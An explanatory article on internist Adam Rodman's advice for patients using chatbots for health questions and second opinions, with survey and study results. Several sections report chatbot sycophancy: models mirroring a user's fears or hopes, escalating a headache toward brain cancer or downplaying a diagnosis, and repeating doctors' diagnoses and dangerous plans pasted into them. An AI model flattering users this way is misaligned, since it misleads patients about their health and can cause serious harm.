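# Adam Rodman on Patients Who Consult Chatbots for Medical Advice and Second Opinions

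## How does Rodman compare chatbots with "Dr. Google"?

Adam Rodman is a general internist and AI researcher in Boston who writes and speaks about how patients should use chatbots such as ChatGPT for health questions. He practices at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, where he directs AI programs at its Carl J. Shapiro education and research center. Harvard Medical School's profile page, *Adam Rodman*, lists him as an associate professor of medicine, though his essays and interviews from earlier in 2026 still have "assistant professor". He also hosts *Bedside Rounds*, a podcast on the history of medicine. A biography in the Massachusetts Medical Society's *Spring Oration Bios* (2026) describes him as a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind who works on oversight systems for patient-facing AI. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy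 and colleagues, 2026) lists him under both Google Research and Beth Israel Deaconess, as one of five authors who led the work. The study tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that takes a patient's history and suggests possible diagnoses, with 100 patients at a primary care clinic in his hospital. Rodman therefore has a professional stake in the kind of product he assesses. But when asked in a March 2026 radio interview, WNYC's *A Doctor's Guide to AI Medical Advice*, whether he recommends one company's model, he said no and praised those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alike.

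These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. A prompt is whatever the user types, including any background. "I have a headache" is a prompt, and so is the same sentence followed by a page of a doctor's notes. The model bases its reply on the prompt and the earlier conversation, so the same complaint can get quite different answers depending on what other information the user has given.

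In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in late June 2026, 34% said they use a chatbot for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use is most common among adults under 30 (44%) and much less common among those 65 and older (17%). KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that 29% of US adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. But in YouGov polling, more Americans said they turn first to a search engine for health guidance (24%) than to an AI tool (8%).

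### From the internet-informed patient to "Dr. Google"

Rodman sees chatbots as the latest stage of patients looking up medical information online, which doctors have dealt with for about 25 years. In a May 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Should you ask ChatGPT for medical advice?*, he begins in the early 2000s with what the medical literature called the "internet-informed patient", who brought articles found online to appointments. Such patients were few and mostly tech-savvy. In the late 2000s, by his account, search engines began to use neural networks, which made them better at finding relevant health pages and predicting what a reader would want to see next. Many more patients then arrived with things they had read, and doctors began to talk about "Dr. Google". The name was often a put-down for patients whose confidence "may or may not have been earned", though Rodman grants that some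 of them knew a great deal about their own health.

The paper *"Dr. Google" consultation and health anxiety among primary healthcare patients* uses the put-down "Dr. Google" interchangeably with cyberchondria, the health anxiety that grows as online searching leads from a mild symptom to frightening diseases. But it also cites studies in which people mostly searched to learn more before seeing a doctor and did not intend to replace the visit. Chatbot users seem similar so far. In a late 2025 survey of more than 5,500 US adults, West Health (2026), working with Gallup, found that over half of recent AI users research health questions before or after seeing a doctor.

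Symptom checkers developed alongside search engines. A user of WebMD's tool typed in symptoms and got a list of possible conditions, ranked from most to least likely. The lists these tools produced were poor. Freethink's *Second opinions in the age of ChatGPT* cites a 2015 analysis of 23 symptom checkers, which found that they listed the correct diagnosis first 34% of the time and in the top 20 only 58% of the time.

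### What chatbots do better, and what they do worse

Rodman told Freethink that WebMD's symptom checker did "relatively simple pattern matching", whereas LLMs are "really, really good" and "often right". Much of the difference comes from what users can tell a chatbot. They can describe a problem in full, including their age, medicines, old notes and a stressful month at work, and then discuss it back and forth. In his 2026 *New York Times* essay, *A Doctor’s Guide to Using A.I. for Better Health*, Rodman argued that these tools can give expert-level medical advice, but that their performance depends almost entirely on having that full account.

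Freethink supports "often right" with a 2025 meta-analysis of 83 studies, in which generative AI diagnosed correctly about 52% of the time, about the same as the physicians in those studies. Comparing that with the symptom checkers' 34% gives only a rough idea of the gain, because the two figures come from different sets of cases. The comparison may well understate what current models can do, since the studies predate them.

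Rodman told the Gazette that LLMs are "at least theoretically" much better than Google at identifying medical conditions. When the interviewer asked about that qualification, he pointed to a study led by Andrew Bean, in which models did very well alone and much worse in conversation with real people. On WNYC he explained that patients know more about their own health than anybody else, but may not know which details separate one condition from another. A doctor draws those details out. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, made the same point in Axios' *The era of Doctor AI is already here*. He said he would ask to hear more if a patient told him "I have a headache", but consumer chatbots "don't naturally do that". OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, disagreed in the same article, saying that health conversations in ChatGPT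 typically run over several turns and include follow-up questions. Rodman tells patients to prompt such questions by asking the chatbot to interview them.

The drawbacks Rodman sees come from the same conversational form. He told the Gazette that LLMs speak with "extreme authority and confidence" no matter what they are saying, and that some people feel they have a relationship with a chatbot, which they do not feel with a page of search results. As a result, he told Freethink, a chatbot can leave patients confident but more wrong than WebMD could ever make them, which makes the job harder for doctors who have to disagree.

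He also points to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Monica Agrawal of Duke University told Axios that when a patient's question includes a misconception, a doctor might push back, but the model is more likely to reinforce it.

### How a headache becomes brain cancer

Rodman usually compares search engines with chatbots using the example of a headache. A person who searches for the symptom gets a page of links, some of them alarming, and clicks on one of those. Recommendation algorithms optimized for engagement then suggest similar pages, and before long the person is reading about glioblastoma multiforme, an aggressive brain cancer. Every page may be accurate, but the algorithms select pages based on what holds the reader's attention, regardless of how likely the disease is.

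In the chatbot version, the person mentions the headache and at first gets sensible caveats, including advice to talk to a doctor. The next few questions show that the person is worried, and the chatbot's replies reflect that worry. Soon the conversation is about frightening types of brain cancer, which Rodman said on WNYC is "almost certainly what you don't have".

He calls this the same phenomenon, and the outcome is the same, but the process differs in ways that affect how hard it is to reverse. A search engine selects from existing pages, and the reader chooses among them. A chatbot writes new text in response to the person's own words, so a fear expressed in one message shapes the next reply. Someone using a search engine also sees several sources side by side, which may contradict each other. A chatbot user gets a single answer that seems to be about their own case, and it sounds as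 confident about tumors as about tension headaches.

In his essay, Rodman says that the models are aligned to users' "unconscious desires": they detect which information resonates most and supply more of it, as if the user wanted it. "Unconscious desires" is loose language, because a model has only the text of the conversation and any records the user supplies, but his idea is clear enough. The model responds to a sign of interest as though it were a request, mistaking one for the other. That would explain how sycophancy could lead a chatbot to bring up cancer, which nobody with a headache wants to hear about.

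The same tendency can also work in the opposite direction. Rodman's other example on WNYC is a patient who has received a bad diagnosis, hopes it is wrong and asks a chatbot for a second opinion. A model that responds to that hope may downplay the diagnosis. Cyberchondria, as researchers describe it, involves growing alarm, but sycophancy can either frighten a healthy person or reassure a sick one, depending on the fears or hopes they bring to the conversation. Rodman's advice to stop and call a doctor when a chat becomes distressing would help the frightened person but not the reassured patient, who has less reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

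### How well established is cyberchondria?

Rodman told the Gazette that research has shown cyberchondria to be "a real phenomenon". That is broadly right for internet search, although the word is older than the "Dr. Google" years in which he places it. *The digital trap in the quest for perfect parenting* notes that some sources trace it to a 1999 *Wall Street Journal* article, and that Webster's New World Dictionary chose it as one of its words of the year in 2008. Psychologists have since defined it fairly precisely. *The Doctor Is In(ternet)* sets out three features: compulsive searching, usually for reassurance; distress that rises because of the searching and stays high; and continued searching despite the distress.

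*Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum* (Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 25 studies and pooled seven of them, with 3,069 participants, to measure how closely cyberchondria is related to health anxiety. A 2026 paper, *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety*, gives the pooled correlation as r = 0.63, which means the two measures share about 40% of their variation. That is a strong link for psychological questionnaires, but cyberchondria could still be distinct from health anxiety.

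A correlation cannot show whether searching makes people anxious, anxious people search more, or both. Schenkel and colleagues conclude that cyberchondria may be best understood as a safety behavior, something an anxious person does to feel safer, but they add that researchers know little about its exact mechanisms. Rodman says search engines "drive people to more and more extreme places," which attributes more of the effect to the technology than this evidence can support. The two main diagnostic manuals, DSM-5-TR and ICD-11, do not list cyberchondria as a disorder.

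The evidence for chatbots is much thinner. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality*, published in October 2026, states that there is not yet direct evidence of generative AI causing cyberchondria. Its hypothesis is that quick, fluent, authoritative-sounding answers that are also incomplete and sometimes contradictory could leave people uncertain, so they keep asking questions. Rodman says the extent to which a chatbot's confident manner could make cyberchondria worse is "under-explored".

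*Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines* (Mendel, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2024 survey of 281 Americans who had used both tools for health questions. The chatbot seemed more human than the search engine to 57% of them, while 11% found the reverse, which fits Rodman's remark about a felt relationship. But respondents reported fewer negative feelings after a chatbot's answers than after search results, which would be surprising if chatbots were generally worse for anxiety. They trusted the two about equally and rated search as more useful. The participants were using the models of early 2024 and came from an online research panel whose members tend to be comfortable with technology. The survey also did not single out people prone to health anxiety, the group Rodman worries about. A sycophantic chatbot might also make people feel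 better whether or not its answers were right.

### His overall verdict

Rodman favors chatbots. He writes in the *Times* that, when patients use them appropriately, they are "the greatest tool for empowering patients since the invention of the internet". He went further in Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI*, calling them the best such tool "ever invented", though he described appropriate use as "a big caveat". He considers it appropriate to use a chatbot to prepare for a doctor's visit or to understand one afterwards, but never to replace the visit, and he uses a stoplight system to sort questions into green, yellow and red. In the *Times* essay, he also warns of risks, including damage to patients' relationships with their doctors and spirals of anxiety.

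Rodman's verdict is hard to test because so much depends on the condition he attaches to it. Cait DesRoches, who runs OpenNotes, a nonprofit that promotes patients' access to their records, told Scientific American that she doesn't think anyone has "any idea how well it works for average patients". The comparison with Google also leaves out people who have no doctor to prepare for. Laura Adams, an adviser to the National Academy of Medicine, argued in the same article that for them the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no care at all, and that a chatbot is "better than nothing". Rodman cautions against using chatbots in place of a doctor, but he has little chance to observe the results because, as he said on WNYC, people who do so are almost by definition not coming to see him. He bases his impression on patients who have already met much of his condition by seeing a doctor.

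## What does he say patients can safely ask a chatbot?

In Rodman's stoplight system, patients can ask a chatbot green questions without involving a doctor. Yellow questions are worth asking, but a doctor should be involved. Patients should not ask red questions at all. The system appears in Harvard Health's *AI in healthcare*, a patient guide that Rodman reviewed, and in his May 2026 interview with the Harvard Gazette. The two versions match on green and red questions but differ on yellow ones.

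| Question | Patient guide | Interview, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a condition in general terms | Green | Green |
| Plan a diet | Green | Green |
| List a drug's common side effects | Not listed | Green |
| Explain a doctor's note or a test result | Green | Yellow |
| Prepare for a visit | Green | Yellow |
| Explore a new symptom | Yellow | Not listed |
| Choose or judge a treatment | Red | Red |

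The difference hardly matters for visit preparation, since the patient is about to see a doctor anyway, but it does matter for test results. A patient who follows the guide could have a chatbot explain a lab report and never ask a doctor about it, whereas in the interview Rodman wants a doctor involved when a result "doesn't entirely make sense". The interview's rule is more cautious and probably better, because a slightly abnormal value can be harmless in one patient and serious in another.

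In both versions, whether a question is safe to ask depends on how much the right answer varies with the patient's circumstances. Hypertension has the same definition for everybody. *9 Doctor-Approved Ways to Use ChatGPT for Health Advice* (Haupt, 2025), a guide for TIME, quotes the cancer specialist Adeel Khan making the same distinction. He says a question about what plasma cells do has "a textbook answer", whatever the patient's age or health. A question about a doctor's note needs more context, and Rodman told the Gazette that patients must supply enough of it and need some skill in prompting. Whether a chemotherapy regimen is correct, or why a doctor chose one drug over another, depends on the physical examination, the medical history and clinical judgment. Rodman calls these "highly contextual questions that the models aren't trained for", though he adds that this might change.

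Context does not explain all of Rodman's placements. A good meal plan for someone with diabetes depends on their medicines and their kidneys, yet he gives it a green light. He gave another reason on WNYC, where a caller described using a chatbot to bring down her blood sugar. He called such coaching low in harm and high in potential benefit, but said he would still want to know that a patient was doing it. Mistakes about treatment can do far more harm. Tanatarova (2026) reports in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* that the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had given her dangerous advice. She had died after tapering off her medication.

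Rodman gives a red light to using a chatbot to choose a treatment, but not to using it to learn about one. He suggested to Haupt that a patient newly diagnosed with gout could list the prescribed drugs and ask what to look out for and when to call the doctor again.

Salmi, Lewis and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well chatbots explain notes in *A proof-of-concept study for patient use of open notes*. They gave three 2024 models (ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5) a real note by a brain cancer specialist and questions that people with brain tumors had helped to write. Several of the researchers work at OpenNotes, which is based at Rodman's hospital. The specialist and the patient described in the note scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, without knowing which model had produced them. The best combinations of model and prompt averaged between 4 and 5 on almost every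 criterion. All three models did poorly at citing evidence, though the questions had not asked for any. The results are encouraging for both versions of the stoplight, but they come from one note and two raters, who often disagreed.

### A headache, step by step

Rodman's preferred use is preparing for an appointment. The average patient gets 18 minutes of face time with a doctor each year, Rodman writes in his *Times* essay, and the vast majority never look at the medical notes that US law entitles them to see. For a new headache, his advice in the essay and the two interviews comes to this:

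1. Log in to the patient portal and copy a relevant note, such as the latest one from the primary care doctor.
2. Remove the name and anything else that identifies the patient.
3. Paste the note into the chatbot with a line or two about the problem and the reason for asking. On WNYC, Rodman's example was a 41-year-old man under a lot of stress who has a bad headache and wants to prepare to talk to his doctor.
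4. Ask the chatbot to "interview me as if you're a doctor", and answer its questions.
5. Ask for a short summary with the top three things to tell the doctor and the top three questions to ask.

To reduce sycophancy, Rodman suggests that patients explain why they are asking. If someone types only that they have a headache and asks what to do, the model has no information about what worries them. The interview also covers symptoms the patient does not have. The absence of a fever or a stiff neck, for instance, makes some frightening causes less likely.

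In Rodman's example of a bothersome cough, the patient first gives the chatbot a current update and has it summarize everything concisely before asking for the three questions. The summary is worth reading closely because medical notes can contain what doctors call "chart lore", such as an old misdiagnosis or a condition that a later test ruled out. A chatbot may build on the error unless the patient catches it.

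### Does the interview help?

The study by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, which Rodman cited to the Gazette, shows why patients might need one. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes how the researchers and a group of doctors drew up ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. When the researchers tested three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) without human participants, the models identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases. Then 1,298 people in Britain worked through scenarios using either a chatbot or their usual resources, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. Those with a chatbot identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Riddle's NPR report, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice,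 studies warn* (2026), puts the figure for choosing the right next step at 43%.

The models chose the right next step only 56.3% of the time on their own. When people used them, accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points on naming the condition but only about 12 on choosing the next step, which means much of the error in that choice came from the models.

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons for the poor results. Users often did not know what to tell the chatbot, slight changes in wording produced very different answers, and the answers mixed good and bad advice that users struggled to tell apart. For example, two users described the symptoms of a brain bleed, and the chatbot correctly sent the one who wrote "worst headache ever" to the hospital but told the one who wrote of a "terrible" headache to lie down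 in a dark room.

Rodman concludes from the study that "user interaction matters a lot", including how clearly people ask their questions. That fits the first of Oxford's three reasons better than the other two. Nobody without medical training could be expected to know that "terrible" was the wrong word. His interview prompt addresses this problem better than advice to write more clearly, because a chatbot that asks how suddenly the headache began relies less on the patient's choice of adjective. OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had used an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since addressed some of the concerns.

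In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested the value of an interview on a much larger scale. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let users guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, while the other four asked follow-up questions. The researchers checked whether the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis participants said a clinician had given them. The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate. Versions that used the standard questions from medical training reached 77.5% accuracy, and those that chose their own reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits Rodman's remark on WNYC that the models have encoded how doctors ask questions.

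However, the Google researchers built the interview into their system, and a patient who types one sentence into an ordinary chatbot may get a less thorough interview. The researchers measured the accuracy of the list of conditions, but Bean's participants also did badly at choosing what to do next, and a better list may not fix that.

Rodman's study with Google is closer to what he advises, since its 100 patients had their AI interview up to five days before an urgent care visit. Brodeur and colleagues found that the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and doctors found its output useful in preparing for the visit. But the study had no control group, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. A physician also watched every conversation live and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards, a safeguard that patients don't have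 at home.

### What to share and what to leave out

In his essay, Rodman asks for "the full picture of your health", but he later warns against giving the chatbot everything. The two pieces of advice are consistent if the full picture means current conditions, medicines and daily life, which fit on a page. Rodman says AI struggles to "pay attention" to large amounts of repetitive text, and years of records contain a lot of repetition, so a patient with a complicated history may get worse answers after uploading all their records. He gives no figures for this effect and expects models to improve.

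Companies have meanwhile made uploading everything much easier. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, and Mount Sinai describes it as a service for health and wellness questions that can connect to medical records and wellness apps. Anthropic has released a feature that imports health information, and Rodman told the Gazette that Microsoft was developing health functions. In the *Times* he says the benefits of automatic imports "aren't obvious yet". The imports also skip two steps of his method, choosing the relevant note and removing the identifiers.

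His remarks on privacy have varied. He told Haupt in October 2025 that anything typed into ChatGPT goes "straight to OpenAI" and that giving a tech company personal health information is "probably not a good thing". On WNYC in March 2026, he agreed with a listener who called the practice a privacy quagmire, but said he felt conflicted because the models are so useful. He removes identifiers from his own questions, though he concedes that "probably everything is potentially re-identifiable" now. In May he told the Gazette that sharing data with an AI firm is "not inherently riskier" than sharing it with a search engine, but added that chatbots are a much bigger security concern in practice because people tell them more. Although the May comparison sounds more relaxed, the practical advice is the same, because a pasted medical note reveals far more than a search for "headache".

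Another reason for care is that HIPAA, the US law that protects medical records held by doctors, hospitals and insurers, does not cover every company that a patient gives them to. Benton (2026), in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, advises patients to consider this before sharing records with tools outside HIPAA. In an October 2026 Pew survey that Tanatarova cites, about 78% of Americans surveyed were open to AI translating medical information for patients, and 51% were worried about privacy and data security.

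Rodman was firmest about medical images, saying that people should not use chatbots to interpret them "at this point". He told Haupt that models which take pictures as well as text are "not actually that good at image interpretation themselves", and he called them "really unreliable" for this purpose. Given an EKG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, a model mostly relies on the text printed at the top and whatever else the patient has said.

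That was in October 2025, and image reading may have improved since. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026) reported in February that AI reads scans better than many doctors do. But it was describing AI in medicine broadly, while Rodman objected to consumer chatbots that appear to read an image but rely on the words around it. Answering his objection would require testing those chatbots on images without the accompanying words. Patients can avoid the problem by pasting in the specialist's written report of the scan, which the Harvard Health guide treats as a green-light use.

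### Why he rules out emergencies

Riddle reports that Rodman discourages people from using AI to triage emergencies, that is, to decide how urgently they need care. The best-known evidence on the danger comes from a Mount Sinai team that tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave the chatbot 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 variants, for 960 responses. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. In 52% of responses to clear emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

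That figure comes from 64 responses about only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). Of those responses, 33 were errors, 28 of them about asthma. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot never under-triaged. It seems to have recognized textbook emergencies but missed cases where the danger lay in how the illness was progressing. In one asthma case, it identified a rising carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, then discounted it partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

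The team also found that adding lab values, vital signs and examination findings to the prompt raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, which supports Rodman's emphasis on context, but did not help in the emergencies. Mentioning that friends or family thought the symptoms were minor made the chatbot more likely to change its advice in borderline cases.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company says the product is meant for conversations with follow-up questions, which the test did not allow, and not for diagnosis or treatment.

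In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) partly support OpenAI. They ran the same cases through six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergency descriptions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original multiple-choice format and 50% of the time when they answered patient-style messages in their own words. But in every free-text error, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, and many of the free-text answers made going to the emergency department depend on something the patient still had to check or report. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general. The results also don't show that ordinary conversation solves the problem, because these tests, too, consisted of a single message and a single reply.

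Newer models still make such mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 comparison on respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Those rates may be tolerable for a patient who has an appointment the next morning, but not for one deciding whether to go to the hospital that night.

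Chatbots sometimes get people to the hospital in time. Haupt describes a 17-year-old in Phoenix who blamed his stomach pain on pizza and ice cream until ChatGPT suggested appendicitis and told him to get it checked. He needed immediate surgery. But Sumant Ranji, who directs a center for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, is stricter than Rodman. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he says patients should not use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now.

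Ranji's rule is easier to follow, because Rodman's requires patients to know that they do not have an emergency. The Harvard Health guide gives a yellow light to asking a chatbot about a new headache as a first step before talking to a health professional. The brain bleed in Bean's study also first appeared to the person typing as a new headache. Neither version of the stoplight covers whether a symptom can wait, which a patient has to decide before starting the interview.

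## When does he think a chatbot's second opinion helps?

Rodman's interest in AI second opinions starts with the harm that diagnostic errors do. In a 2024 essay for the health news site STAT, Rodman and Raj Manrai, a Harvard computer scientist who builds diagnostic AI, estimate that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans each year. About 15 diseases account for half of the serious harm, and many of them are common, such as heart disease and breast cancer. The essay also cites a study of hospital patients who got worse and moved to intensive care. Doctors had made a diagnostic error in 23% of those cases, and 17% of the errors caused severe harm or death. Manrai and Rodman call diagnostic errors "stubbornly persistent" 25 years after the Institute of Medicine's landmark 1999 report on medical error. In his *Times* essay, Rodman writes that decades of policy reforms have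 "barely moved this number".

Their example of what AI might do is a boy with chronic pain whom 17 doctors had failed to diagnose. His mother put his MRI reports and other parts of his history into ChatGPT, which named tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis and operated.

A chatbot could prevent only some of these errors. Manrai and Rodman acknowledge that many of the causes are outside doctors' control, and no second opinion helps if a test result never reaches anyone. A chatbot could help with the errors they attribute to human cognition, where the facts were available but the doctor drew the wrong conclusion.

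### How a second reader can catch an error

Doctors work from a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and rule out those that don't fit. They can go wrong by leaving the right condition off the list or settling on one too early. A second reader helps most by approaching the case differently from the doctor.

The physician Dhruv Khullar watched a demonstration of this at Harvard and described it in his 2025 *New Yorker* essay, *If AI Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* An internist, Daniel Restrepo, competed against CaBot, a program that Manrai and a doctoral student had built on OpenAI's o3 model. The patient was a 41-year-old man with fevers, swollen ankles, a painful rash on his shins and nodules in his lungs. Both diagnosed Löfgren syndrome, a rare form of the inflammatory disease sarcoidosis, though Restrepo had six weeks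 to prepare and CaBot had six minutes. Rodman pointed out afterwards that Restrepo had reasoned from the symptoms as a group, whereas CaBot had built its list of possible diagnoses around the pattern of the nodules on the CT scan, which most doctors probably would not do.

Models also do very well on accuracy alone. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases. On 302 of those cases, a group of 20 internists did so 15.9% of the time.

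### His conditions for patients

Rodman uses privacy-compliant models for second opinions in his own practice, but he tells patients to be cautious. He wants them to see a doctor first. He told Freethink that they should then give the chatbot as much context and objective data as they can, and make it clear "that you want to know what else it could be". The mother in the STAT essay did roughly this when she supplied written MRI reports after getting the opinions of 17 doctors.

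Rodman also says patients who share a medical note with a chatbot may not want to include the doctor's assessment of what is wrong, because it could sway the chatbot's answer. A note usually contains that assessment along with the patient's account, the examination and test results, and a plan.

Finally, patients should take the answer back to a doctor before acting on it. In the *Times* he calls an AI second opinion a "conversation starter". He told Haupt that a patient whose treatment has not worked could upload the documentation and write, "I didn't get any better; what else could this be?" That is a good time to ask, since the failed treatment is evidence the doctor did not have at the first visit. But the documentation will include the assessment unless the patient cuts it, and other parts of the note can reveal it too, such as a prescription for colchicine, which points to gout.

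Fear can also distort the answer, as in Rodman's WNYC example of the patient who hopes a bad diagnosis is wrong. The wording of a question alone can distort it too. Adeel Khan, the cancer specialist, told Haupt that he asked ChatGPT why doctors prefer chemotherapy to immunotherapy for a certain cancer, and it listed the advantages of chemotherapy. He recommends asking which treatment is preferred and what the pros and cons of each are.

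Rodman's question, "what else could this be?", is also slightly leading. It prompts the model for alternatives even when the doctor is right, and a patient who dreads a diagnosis may latch onto the mildest one. Asking for the evidence for and against each possibility, including the doctor's diagnosis, would be more balanced. But the patient would have to save that diagnosis for a later message so that it doesn't influence the model's first answer.

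### Does the doctor's diagnosis sway the model?

Rodman and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere have studied whether a chatbot helps doctors with diagnosis. In their first trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases based on real patients. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for the model alone. Rodman had expected the chatbot to help, and he read the chat logs to find out why it had not. "They didn't listen to AI when AI told them things they didn't agree with," he said in The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024). His co-author Jonathan Chen noticed that many doctors had used the chatbot like a search engine and that only a fraction had pasted in the whole case. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers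 did not test either, as the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

The team then designed a system to make doctors and the model work together. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions and the same set of cases. They randomly assigned 70 doctors to two groups. In one, 27 doctors saw the model's opinion before giving their own. In the other, 43 answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise them. The system also compared the two opinions and critiqued each diagnosis.

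Doctors who consulted the model first averaged 85%. Those who answered first and then consulted it averaged 82%, up from 75% on their initial answers, which served as the baseline. The second opinion helped these doctors, whose scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The model alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the averages of the doctors who used it.

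According to the preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the researchers had told the model to analyze each case independently "BEFORE" considering the doctor's answers, but it often failed to do so. In a sample of 29 cases where the model went second, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. As a baseline for chance overlap, the researchers also checked 29 cases where the model hadn't seen the doctor's answers, and its list included all three diagnoses in only 3%.

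This supports Rodman's advice and makes it more specific. A patient who wants an independent answer has to leave the doctor's opinion out, because telling the chatbot to ignore it is not enough. But the researchers thought of this analysis only after seeing the transcripts, and the sample was small. They also measured the chatbot's agreement with the doctor, which would be harmless where the doctor was right.

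Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran 61 published hospital cases through eight models in 21 configurations, with and without a doctor's reasoning. When the doctor's list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model. For GPT-5 it was 10.4 points with reasoning turned off but only 1.7 to 4.4 at higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Rodman's precaution therefore matters less with newer reasoning models than it did with GPT-4.

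When the doctor's list did contain the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often with the doctor's assessment than without it. This gain is much larger than the loss, but it is a weak reason to leave the assessment in, because some of it came from copying and a patient who already has the right diagnosis learns little from a chatbot that repeats it. A second opinion is most valuable when the doctor is wrong, and in those cases the assessment makes the chatbot's answer worse.

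Patients can get both benefits by asking the chatbot first without the doctor's assessment, then pasting the assessment in and asking the chatbot to compare it with its own answer. Telling the chatbot that the doctor was unsure, if that is true, may also help. Lopez and colleagues found that in three newer models, signaling the doctor's uncertainty restored the accuracy lost to a misleading assessment and kept the benefit of a correct one.

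### Why diagnosis and not treatment?

Rodman accepts a chatbot's help with a diagnosis but not with a treatment plan, where he says models "frequently fall short". He makes the same distinction with his red light, because treatment depends so heavily on context. A doctor can often check a suggested diagnosis with an examination or a test, and a wrong suggestion usually leads to worry, lost time and perhaps an unnecessary test. But a patient may be able to carry out a bad treatment plan at home without anyone noticing.

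His team's own results don't show that models are worse at treatment. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which Rodman also co-wrote, describes a separate trial on decisions about managing patients' care. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 doctors worked through five cases, and GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points. This gain was larger than the one for diagnosis in the first trial, though the tasks and scoring may explain the difference. These doctors could reject bad suggestions, which a patient may not be able to do. The case for Rodman's rule therefore depends more on who acts on the advice than on whether models are worse at treatment.

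Lopez and colleagues also included harmful next steps in the misleading doctor's reasoning and checked whether the models repeated them. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their highest reasoning settings. A chatbot that has read a doctor's plan may agree with a dangerous one, so patients should remove the plan as well as the assessment from what they share with it.

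One patient who spoke to Freethink broke Rodman's rule and got a good result. He had prostate cancer and was relying on a local surgeon who dismissed other treatments. ChatGPT's most useful advice was to see other doctors. It suggested that he also consult a radiation oncologist and directed him to a well-regarded cancer center, where specialists now treat him. He still uses ChatGPT to help decide on treatments.

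### What trials of doctors can tell patients

The finding that a model copies a diagnosis it has been shown probably applies to patients too, because the model receives much the same text whoever pastes it in. The improvement in doctors' scores may not. Ranji notes that models diagnose well from a structured summary of the case, which clinicians learn to write. In both diagnostic trials, the researchers supplied that summary, with examination findings and test results. Patients have to provide their own, and Bean's participants often left out important details.

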